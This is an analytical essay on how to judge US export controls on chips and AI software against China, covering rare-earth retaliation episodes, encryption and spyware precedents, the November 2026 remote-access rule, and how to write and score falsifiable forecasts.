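The variance τ² counts twice because both the policy in the study and the next one may differ from the average policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* is 10 percentage points and τ is 30. The typical prediction error is then about 44 points. Studying a hundred times as many companies would reduce *s* to 1 point but would reduce the prediction error only to 42. Averaging the results with those from four more policies, each studied with the original number of companies, would reduce it to 33. A study of one policy can't estimate τ.

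Some evidence suggests that the effects vary. After the 2007 rule, affected Chinese companies bought fewer of the restricted goods from other countries as well as from the US. But *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that recent US restrictions on the semiconductor industry increased exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the EU, Japan and Singapore. A Chinese company that can buy a Japanese machine has less reason to develop its own, so the 2007 result may not apply.

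Washington revised the Entity List 30 times between 2018 and 2022, so it provides more episodes than the 2007 rule. But those revisions came during one trade war between the same two governments, while Chinese subsidies were growing, so they are far from 30 independent tests. They also targeted particular companies, whereas the October 2022 rules restricted advanced chips for buyers throughout China. Those rules affected every Chinese company to some degree. Researchers could compare companies that needed many advanced chips with those that needed few, but the comparison would miss any effect that both groups shared.

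A few episodes in other countries provide further evidence. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's cuts to rare-earth exports in 2010 spurred innovation abroad, and that a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. These cases support the idea that losing a supplier can encourage innovation, but they are not a random sample. Studies of the sanctions on Russia from 2014 reach different conclusions about whether targeted companies lost or gained revenue, and one that found gains attributed them to government support. Research on the costs to American exporters also relies on few cases. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses detailed export transaction records, but its natural experiment is a single set of controls, those on Russia in 2014.

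Commentators often apply findings about one policy to another. CEPA, in an article criticising the Biden administration's chip controls, cited a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 as evidence that US pressure "appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation". That period ended three years before the first of those chip controls. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (2026), by Blanding and Liu's co-author Wen, warns policymakers now turning to export controls in its summary that the strategy "may backfire". The warning is reasonable, but the 2007 study can't show how likely a backfire is for AI chips, because the restricted goods it covered came from many industries and most were probably easier to replace than Nvidia's best processor.

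### How far behind Chinese AI is

National measures avoid the problem of adding up companies' gains and losses, but they currently support different conclusions. Estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models about three months behind the leading ones overall and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap in computing capacity is far larger. Rhodium Group projects a twelvefold American lead in 2027 if Washington enforces the controls strictly.

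Measuring the effect of export controls requires estimating how large the gaps in models and computing capacity would be without them. Critics of the controls can cite the small gap in models, and supporters can cite the large gap in computing capacity, but neither gap alone shows what the controls did.

Chinese computing capacity is also hard to count. Chinese companies use data centres abroad as well as at home, and China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that US sanctions and export controls may have made owners more secretive, but that the effect on its data was limited. The number of Chinese systems added to its database fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024.

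Computing capacity is a better measure of the controls' direct effect than model quality, because it is closer to what the controls restrict. Model quality also depends on training methods, which companies in both countries publish. A Chinese company can therefore train a model that scores almost as well as the best American ones and still lack the chips to run it for as many customers or test as many new ideas.

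## Two claimed patterns tested by events in 2026

A claim about how two governments bargain with each other has to be tested against an episode that occurred after the claim was made, rather than against company data. In 2026, a new episode tested each of two claims about US technology controls, both of which were based on two earlier episodes. The first claim is that when Washington tightens its controls, Beijing restricts exports of rare earths and Washington then retreats. The second is that export controls on software never work.

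### The two retreats of 2025

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the supply. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced very high tariffs. Two days later, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, which immediately slowed shipments. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes what followed. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped all rare-earth exports. The US responded by restricting chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and by suspending licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments agreed that China would license rare-earth exports again, and that the US would lift its new controls and let Nvidia sell the H20.

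The other founding episode began with the affiliates rule of 30 September 2025. On 9 October, China announced a much broader set of rare-earth controls, which also covered foreign goods containing Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China also suspended its new controls for a year.

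Both episodes fit the claim, but imperfectly. A tariff, not an export control, prompted China's licences in April. The H20 restriction came five days after the licences, so it can't have provoked them. The Ascend guidance is more likely to have provoked retaliation, since the complete halt followed it. Washington also escalated before it gave way, so an analyst writing at the end of May could have concluded that Chinese retaliation leads the US to escalate further.

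Much of what Washington gave up in June consisted of controls it had adopted only weeks earlier. Allowing sales of the H20 chip was a more substantial concession, though Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for it. In the autumn truce, both sides made concessions and returned roughly to their September positions. That still favoured Beijing, because it had set out to stop the affiliates rule.

How much these episodes can support the claim depends on when it was made. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion from late September 2025, one contributor already saw a pattern of "A lot of giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing". Another thought that the fear of losing rare earths was making the administration less willing to expand chip controls in a big way. The affiliates rule, issued within days, fit the second view poorly, but the retaliation and suspension that followed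 fit the first well. For these contributors, the autumn was a new case. Someone who noticed the pattern only after the November truce had already used both episodes to form it, and would need events from 2026 to test it.

### The tightenings the claim leaves out

Washington had tightened its chip controls three times before 2025, and on none of those occasions did it retreat.

| US measure | China's response | Rare-earth exports restricted? | US retreat? |
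|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rules | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December; licences for gallium and germanium the following summer | No | No; tightened again in October 2023 |
| October 2023 update | Licences for graphite three days later; ban on exporting rare-earth magnet technology in December | Technology only | No; tightened again in December 2024 |
| December 2024 rules | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US the next day | No | No; the AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025 |
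| April–May 2025 tariffs and Ascend guidance | Licences for rare earths, then a complete halt | Yes | Yes, in June |
| September 2025 affiliates rule | Broad rare-earth controls on 9 October | Yes | Yes, in November |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Protests and a warning of countermeasures | Not by 25 November | Not by 2 December |

The full sequence therefore occurred in two of the five earlier cases. Laplace's formula gives a 43% chance of it occurring next time, but would give 75% to someone who knew only about the two cases where it occurred.

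A defender could widen "rare earths" to include any critical mineral, since gallium and graphite also matter to chipmakers and the military. Under that definition, Beijing retaliated promptly in four of the five cases, but Washington retreated after only two of those four. The wider definition therefore strengthens the claim that Beijing retaliates but weakens the claim that Washington then retreats.

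A better defence is that Beijing did not use its strongest weapon, cutting off rare earths, until April 2025. The omitted cases refute the idea that tightening always brings rare-earth retaliation, but not the narrower idea that Washington gives way once Beijing cuts off rare earths. Beijing has done so twice, and Washington gave way both times.

The change of president is a serious rival explanation even to that narrower version. All three omitted cases took place under President Biden, whose officials presented chip controls as national security measures and did not offer to trade them away. Both retreats took place under President Trump, whose administration used export controls as bargaining chips. The weapon and the president changed within a few months of each other, so an analyst can't tell from these five cases which change explains the retreats. An analyst would learn a lot from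 how a different president responded to a rare-earth cutoff.

The count also depends on how large a measure must be to qualify as tightening. CSIS reports that the US added 154 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2023 and 264 in 2024. If each round of additions were a separate tightening, the share of tightenings followed by rare-earth retaliation and retreat would be tiny.

Several smaller US measures in 2026 show how Beijing usually responds:

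- When the Commerce Department moved to close what it called regulatory loopholes in the chip industry, China's commerce ministry urged it to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), from 4 June.
- After the Pentagon added companies to its list of Chinese military companies, China put 10 US organisations under export controls on 22 June and barred government purchases from 46 American companies, as Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) reported.
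- On 5 August, China answered US restrictions on telecoms, robotics and other products with tighter controls on drone exports, penalties on six US organisations and a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).
- When the State Department sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba on 5 November, the commerce ministry objected and reserved the right to act, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

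The June response could be counted as rare-earth retaliation or not. Two of the ten organisations were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, American rare-earth producers that Washington had funded to reduce its dependence on China. But China was cutting off certain goods to these companies, not cutting off rare earths to American factories. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls the June measures largely symbolic, and China's commerce ministry described the August measures as "overall restrained". On this record, Beijing often retaliates, usually with measures much milder than a rare-earth embargo.

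The opposite problem is that Washington may have avoided some tightenings because it feared the response. CNAS wrote in January 2026 that the administration had held back from new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. If so, Beijing's threat was working, but a count of episodes would miss it.

Washington may also delay for reasons other than fear of Beijing. On 11 November, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had again stalled curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China, although Trump had approved action three times, according to their sources. An outside observer might have attributed the delay to China. Lutnick may also have worried about retaliation, but showing that would require evidence of his reasons beyond the delay itself.

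### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule is a fair test of the claim because it was a major tightening. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A week before the rule came out, China had extended its pause on rare-earth controls by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). If China had restricted rare earths immediately, it would have broken a commitment it had just renewed.

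Beijing first responded with a conditional threat. On 17 November the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left the chip dispute unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

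Washington did not soften the rule afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said when he returned from Asia that the proper restrictions were in place and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven more Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

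The next day, China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its one-year suspension of a December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was about to expire. Beijing could have let the ban return without announcing anything new, but it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to US military users stayed in force. China had never suspended that ban, so it was not a response to the new rule.

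The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) offers several explanations for this restraint. Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Trump had just pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China who had resigned as chief executive over a scandal. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing is keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

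It is too early to judge the claim as a whole. China took one day to retaliate in December 2024, two days after the April 2025 tariffs and nine days after the affiliates rule. By 25 November, nine days after the remote-access rule, it had not restricted any minerals. That already disproves any claim that China would retaliate as fast as it did in 2025, but nobody seems to have made one. Beijing also has a sensible reason to wait. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. How much of that China loses depends on enforcement, which has barely begun.

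The second half of the claim, that Washington retreats in response to rare-earth retaliation, hasn't been tested because there has been no retaliation yet. So far, threats alone have not produced a quick withdrawal. On 29 November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the US would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as Tao reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

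Events in the coming weeks could make the result harder to interpret. A US investigation into Chinese overcapacity may lead to new tariffs around the end of the year, and the truce's pause on rare-earth controls expires on 10 January. If China restricts rare earths in January, it may be responding to the tariffs. If Washington loosens the remote-access rule after Trump and Xi meet at the G20 in December, Nvidia's lobbying would explain the change as well as fear of Beijing would. Rhodium Group thinks the US will most likely keep its controls without fully enforcing them, partly out of concern about retaliation. Both sides of the argument would probably cite that outcome as support.

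Suppose that, if the claim is broadly right, tightening brings rare-earth retaliation within three months 80% of the time, and that if it isn't, the rate is 40%, as in the five earlier cases. Retaliation within three months would then double the odds that the claim is right, and no retaliation would cut them to a third, but neither result would settle the question.

### Which terms could move

The retreat claim fixed less in advance than it seems to have done.

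| Term | Fixed before November 2026? | How a defender could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments and the order of events | Yes | Little room |
| Rare earths as the weapon | Yes, in the wording | Count gallium, drones or sanctions on rare-earth companies |
| What counts as US tightening | No | Say that the remote-access rule only closed a loophole in existing policy |
| What counts as a US retreat | No | Count weak enforcement, or Bessent's view that no further restrictions are needed |
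| Time allowed | No | Say that Beijing is still waiting |
| Exceptions | None named | Add one for summits, for the 2027 congress or for Huang's return |

The exceptions in the last row may well be true. Xi's political calendar is a plausible reason for restraint, and an expert who had named it in October would deserve credit. Offered after November, it explains only the case that suggested it and has not yet been used to predict anything. The same caution applies to critics of the claim. Nine quiet days are too few to reject it, since both American retreats in 2025 took more than a month.

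### Software: encryption and spyware

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos and Fable. Critics objected that export controls on software never work, citing controls on encryption in the 1990s and on spyware more recently. The department later issued authorisations, and the order has since ended.

The encryption story is mostly about Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away in 1991. US law then treated strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. People copied PGP onto computers overseas almost immediately. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally ship abroad. The government lifted most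 of its restrictions on commercial encryption around 2000.

The policy failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, but it had more success with products that ordinary people used. Netscape sold an international version of its web browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995, a researcher in France broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days. For several years, many foreigners who had never heard of PGP used encryption that a capable intelligence agency could presumably break. Whether that means the policy worked depends on whom the government wanted to stop, and the cost to American companies is a separate question.

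The record on spyware is even less one-sided. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to cover "intrusion software", or tools for secretly accessing phones and computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out in 2015, security researchers protested that its wording would also cover the tools they used to find and report flaws. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States did not adopt a rule until 2021. Meanwhile, companies kept selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

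But licensing rules did cause trouble for some sellers. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher, a Munich spyware company, over unlicensed exports, and it became insolvent in 2022 during the investigation. Other companies could sell similar tools, so this may have done little to reduce spyware worldwide. Still, a critic who says that controls on spyware never work has to explain why FinFisher's insolvency doesn't count.

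The critics' pair leaves out a third software case. In the spring of 2025, Washington restricted chip-design software that Chinese companies badly needed. CSIS reports that Beijing moved money to domestic developers, and that its urgency did not fade when Washington lifted the controls a few weeks later. The restriction backfired as a way of keeping China dependent, but it may have worked as a bargaining chip, since Washington lifted it in exchange for Chinese promises on rare earths. Whether this case supports or contradicts the critics therefore depends on how success is defined.

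Even if both of the critics' precedents were complete failures, Laplace's formula would still give the next control a 25% chance of success.

PGP is also a poor match for Mythos and Fable. Anyone who had PGP had the whole program and could copy it without limit. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls or rents, and customers send requests over the Internet. The company can close an account, whereas nobody could recall a copy of PGP from a foreign hard drive. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption from published mathematics, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of scarce chips.

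Despite this comparison, the order could partly fail. Foreign users might get access through a reseller, or a thief might copy the model itself, which would then spread much as PGP did. Many customers could also switch to a Chinese model that was only a few months behind. For them, a control on one American company's products might be little more than an inconvenience.

### What "work" would have to mean

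Nobody can say whether the June order worked without first deciding what it was for.

| Purpose | Evidence that the order worked | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the models away from certain foreign users | Those users lost access and found no way round the order | They carried on through resellers, or with a stolen copy |
| Slow down rival developers | Rivals took longer to match the models than they otherwise would have | Rivals caught up just as quickly |
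| Gain time or bargaining power | The government got the safeguards or other changes it wanted before lifting the order | It lifted the order without them |

The authorisations don't settle the question. A critic can say that officials had to make exceptions because the order was unworkable, while a supporter can say that export controls are meant to work by requiring and granting permission. Choosing between these readings requires knowing who received the authorisations, on what conditions, and whether the department had planned from the start to grant them.

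The end of the order is weak evidence that it failed, for similar reasons. Governments lift controls that have failed, but also those that have achieved their purpose or that they can trade for something. Suppose officials lift 70% of failed controls within six months and 50% of successful ones (both figures are invented). Learning that an order ended within six months would then multiply the odds that it had failed by only 1.4.

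An order this brief is a particularly poor test of whether controls slow rivals down. Developers take months to train a new model, so most of any delay would show up after the order had ended. If the order backfired by convincing foreign customers that they can no longer rely on an American supplier, as CSIS describes for chip-design software, that would also show up afterward.

"Never" is the only term in the software claim that was firmly fixed in advance, and one clear success would refute it. Critics of the order can reinterpret all the other terms. If the order kept foreign users out, they can reply that a model running on the developer's servers is a service, not software, though they themselves applied the software precedents to it. They can also say that rivals would have caught up eventually, since the claim has no time limit. Supporters of the order have just as much room to reinterpret.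 If foreign users got round it, supporters can say that its real purpose was to buy time.

Anthropic's records of which foreign customers lost access in June, along with information on what those customers used instead, would be much better evidence than the date the order ended.

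## Turning a pattern claim into a forecast that can fail

Commentators could have avoided much of the argument over the events of 2026 by writing down in advance what would count as a hit or a miss. For example, the claim that export controls speed up Chinese AI might be rewritten as a forecast that tighter chip controls will narrow the gap between the best Chinese and American models.

That forecast is still too vague to score. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) say a forecasting question should pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The chip forecast fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask which controls, which gap and by when.

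### Writing the question

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a good trigger because it is large and has a clear date. It applies to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in US chip rules. That is roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

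The rule could still change. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold as one of the main points for companies to comment on. Raising the threshold tenfold would leave the rule in force but remove much of the tightening, so the forecast should count only if the threshold stays at 12 million or lower. The believer and the sceptic must also decide how to treat weak enforcement. The simplest choice is to use the written rule as the trigger, so that neither can use weak enforcement as an excuse later.

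The choice of measure alone could decide whether a forecast succeeds, so a believer and a sceptic using different indexes could both claim to be right. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis, uses two indexes to compare American models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's.

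scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because it allows for the difficulty of each test, whereas short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Either would do for a forecast if both people agree on it beforehand. Some other published figures would not. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's estimate of the gap as 2.7%, but a percentage difference in test scores does not convert into a number of months. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That is easy to confuse with the Chinese gap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American and French companies release them too.

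Even on one index, "the gap" can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is the time since an American model first scored as high as China's best model does now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match the best American model. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months and the forward-looking gap at 11 months, counting from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The backward-looking gap is better for resolving a forecasting question because it can be measured without making another forecast.

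The question also has to specify whether the gap is measured in months or index points. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. But its four-month gap between open and closed models in 2026 corresponds to 8 points, a pace of about 24 points a year. At the faster pace, the same gap in points equals fewer months. China could therefore fall further behind in points while the gap in months shrinks.

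Measurement error also matters. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That interval spans about two to four months of progress at those two rates. If the believer expects the rule to narrow the gap by only a month, this error could easily hide the effect, and a 90% forecast would be too confident.

A result from early 2027 would reveal little about the rule, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and developers then need months to train new models. A forecast date in the 2030s would be too far off, since Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasts three to five years ahead become hard to tell from random guesses. Someone who expects a backfire only in the 2030s should name something that ought to happen by the end of 2027 if they are right.

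| Part of the question | Wording | What the wording prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The remote-access rule stays in force until 31 December 2027 with a threshold of 12 million or lower | Treating a repealed or much weaker rule as a test |
| Measure | Months since an American model first matched the score of China's best model on Epoch AI's index | Switching to a more favourable index |
| Models included | Models that any paying customer can use or anyone can download, with nationality decided by the ultimate parent company | Arguing about secret or restricted models |
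| Comparison | The average at the ends of the six months from May to October 2026, against July to December 2027 | Picking the day after an impressive release |
| Source | Scores that Epoch AI publishes on 31 January 2028, for both periods | Comparing scores from two versions of the index |
| Result | Yes if the later average is shorter, otherwise no | Calling an unchanged gap a partial success |
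| Cancellation | No score if the condition fails or Epoch AI stops publishing the index | Inventing a substitute after seeing the outcome |

### The base rate

The believer and the sceptic next need to estimate how often the gap would narrow over a similar period without a new control. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. All of those measurements come after the October 2022 controls, so they include no period without controls. An analyst can look at years with no major tightening, but there are very few.

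The starting gap also matters, because a gap of 14 months is more likely to narrow than a gap of four, whatever Washington does. K3's gap of about five months was shorter than average, which suggests some widening, but Chinese developers' recent progress suggests narrowing. A sceptic who finds these reasons about equally strong could settle on 50%.

Without a base rate, a good record can look more impressive than it is. fp21 describes a US Defense Department project that predicted rebellions and other unrest with more than 90% accuracy. For rare events such as rebellion, always predicting no change from the previous year was also more than 90% accurate. That simple rule missed every change, while the project's best model predicted 56% of them. Someone who claims to have predicted the direction of Chinese AI should have to beat a similarly simple rule.

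### Scoring the believer and the sceptic

Both people should write down a number, because "likely" is compatible with almost any result. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate. Each person can also make a second estimate from different assumptions before settling on a number. Gill and colleagues recommend this technique to historians for exposing their own biases.

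Suppose the believer gives a 90% chance that the gap will narrow and the sceptic gives 50%. The table shows their Brier scores for each outcome, where a lower score is better.

| Result | Believer's score | Sceptic's score | Effect on the odds that the believer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap narrows | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | × 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
| The gap does not narrow | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | × 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 |

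Over many such questions, the believer's average score beats the sceptic's only if the gap narrows more than 70% of the time. The believer loses much more from a miss than they gain from a hit. A miss cuts the odds in the believer's favour to a fifth, and it takes three hits to make up the loss. From even odds, five straight hits bring them to about 19 to 1 and a sixth brings them to 34 to 1, so passing 20 to 1 takes six.

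Even if the believer's 90% is right, the chance of six straight hits is only 53%. Allowing for occasional misses, it would take about eight cases on average to reach 20 to 1 in the believer's favour. If the sceptic's 50% is right, it would take about six to reach 20 to 1 against the believer. At one case a year, either result would take longer than most governments last, and consecutive years are not fully independent.

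The contest compares only the forecasts that people enter. Someone who thinks that controls hold China back might put the chance that the gap narrows at 20%. If it didn't narrow, that person would score 0.04 and beat both of the others. Without that third forecast, repeated cases in which the gap didn't narrow would seem to confirm the sceptic's view that the controls make no difference, even if they were slowing China down.

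These scores may not be directly comparable with published ones. The Good Judgment Project's tournament used the original Brier score, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it would double every number in the table. The organisers also chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, and a commentator who answers easier questions can get a better score without being a better forecaster.

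A pattern can pass its tests and later stop holding. fp21 describes a CIA-sponsored model that used data from 1955 to 1994 to identify countries at risk of civil war, coups and similar crises. It correctly predicted 86% of the cases of instability in the next ten years but only 35% in the ten years after that. Someone who believes in a pattern, and whose forecasts come true while China depends on American chips, should expect to test the pattern again if that dependence ends.

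### Rhodium Group's two policies

Rhodium Group compares the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under strict enforcement with the ratio under a transactional policy. Strict enforcement would mean restricting remote access, stopping chip smuggling and withdrawing licences for H200 sales. Under the transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud companies.

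| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows weakly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional policy | 7, the peak | 5 | 3 |

Each forecast applies only if Washington adopts the policy it assumes. If Washington enforces the controls strictly, the 2027 figure will test whether that cuts Chinese access to computing power as much as Rhodium Group expects, but not whether Chinese models fall behind, because better training methods could make up for some of the missing chips. If Washington chooses the transactional policy, a ratio of 3 or 5 in 2030 would support the estimates of Chinese access and production. It would not show whether selling access gives the US influence over China, the main argument for the policy.

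A ratio of 5 in 2030 would be particularly hard to interpret. It could result from strict enforcement combined with strong Chinese production, or from a transactional policy combined with weak Chinese production. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to measure Chinese chip output as well as the ratio.

In the worst backfire the table's scenarios allow, strict enforcement would guarantee strong Chinese production and the transactional policy would guarantee weak production. Even then, the ratio would be 5 under both policies. Strict enforcement would leave the US with a smaller lead in 2030 only if Chinese production exceeded Rhodium Group's optimistic case. Someone who believes the backfire claim can forecast production that high, argue that the effect will come after 2030, or limit the claim to the quality of models. These are different claims, so the believer should choose one now.

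Rhodium Group's ratios are single estimates without probabilities, so they have no Brier score yet. An analyst could turn one into a scorable forecast by writing, "If Washington withdraws the H200 licences by March 2027 and keeps the remote-access rule all year, there is an 80% chance that the ratio will be at least 9 in December." The analyst added the 80%, the dates and the cutoff of 9, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

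They would also have to agree on who counts the smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. The estimate draws partly on trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Part of this gap is harmless, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them, so a server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. But the servers' average price suggests to Nanos and colleagues that many contain AI chips. If a Chinese total had left out smuggled chips and including them raised it by 50%, a ratio of 12 would fall to 8.

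A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition is never met. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at the maximum the US allows would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. If Chinese companies buy far fewer chips, we can't test that estimate. Rhodium Group could make its work easier to test by publishing a ratio for the mixed policy it considers most likely.

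### Why conditional forecasts don't show cause

FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that US intelligence agencies use crowd forecasts to predict the effects of government action. An obvious method is to subtract the forecast if the government doesn't act from the forecast if it does, but this can badly misestimate the effect even when both forecasts are accurate. For example, the chance that the gap narrows if Washington tightens the controls, minus the chance that it narrows if Washington doesn't, may be very different from the effect of tightening them.

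Suppose there is a 50% chance that Chinese developers make a technical breakthrough. If they do, there is an 80% chance that the gap will narrow and an 80% chance that an alarmed Washington will tighten the controls. If they don't, each chance is 20%. In this example the controls have no effect at all. Yet the chance of narrowing is 68% if Washington tightens and 32% if it doesn't:

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

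(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32

The 36-point difference arises because a tightening is a sign that China has made a breakthrough. Forecasters could reduce the problem by forecasting separately with and without a breakthrough, but they would have to think of every such cause. Organisers could also compare forecasts made just before and just after a surprise announcement, when little else has changed. The comparison would show how much forecasters think the control matters, though they could be mistaken.

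The believer's forecast could also come true for a reason unrelated to the remote-access rule. For example, the gap might narrow in 2027 because Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. A correct forecast would make the believer's theory more credible than the sceptic's, but only a comparison of companies affected by the rule with unaffected ones, or detailed evidence from inside a company, could establish the cause.

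Forecasts can also change what they predict. If respected forecasters gave a 90% chance that the gap would narrow, US officials might enforce the rule more strictly and stop it from narrowing. The cancellation clause covers a repeal of the rule, but not small changes in enforcement. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the result is known would avoid this problem but make them useless as a warning. One compromise is to publish them with a second forecast of how US officials will respond.

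People may also skew their forecasts to promote a policy. Page, Aiken and Murdick, who ran a public forecasting project, recognised this risk but thought the benefits generally outweighed it. Publishing forecasters' scores discourages this, but a lobbyist may accept a bad score in 2028 if the forecast helps win a favourable rule in 2027.

### Breaking up a large claim

A strategist may care more about how many customers Chinese companies can serve than about the gap on an index, which doesn't measure that. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* calls this problem the "rigor-relevance trade-off", in which questions that are easier to score may help less with the decision.

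In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set up a project called Foretell to make large questions measurable. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the method using three scenarios for 2025: US-China tensions rise and the AI industry booms, tensions rise and the industry declines, or tensions fall and the industry booms. For each scenario, the paper lists trends that should come before it, such as rising tensions, and identifies public data for each trend. The data for tensions cover trade, visas for skilled Chinese workers, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

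About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast these numbers. Page and colleagues compared each of the crowd's forecasts with a projection from past data. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that a departure from a steady trend counted for more than one from an erratic trend. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 142/156, or 0.9.

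The four scores for tensions were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the Japanese flights a tenth raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not calculate a total for each scenario because errors in choosing and weighting the data would accumulate. They judged the two scenarios with rising tensions more likely. But the largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which pointed to the scenario with falling tensions. Their conclusion therefore depended on treating that number as one sign among several.

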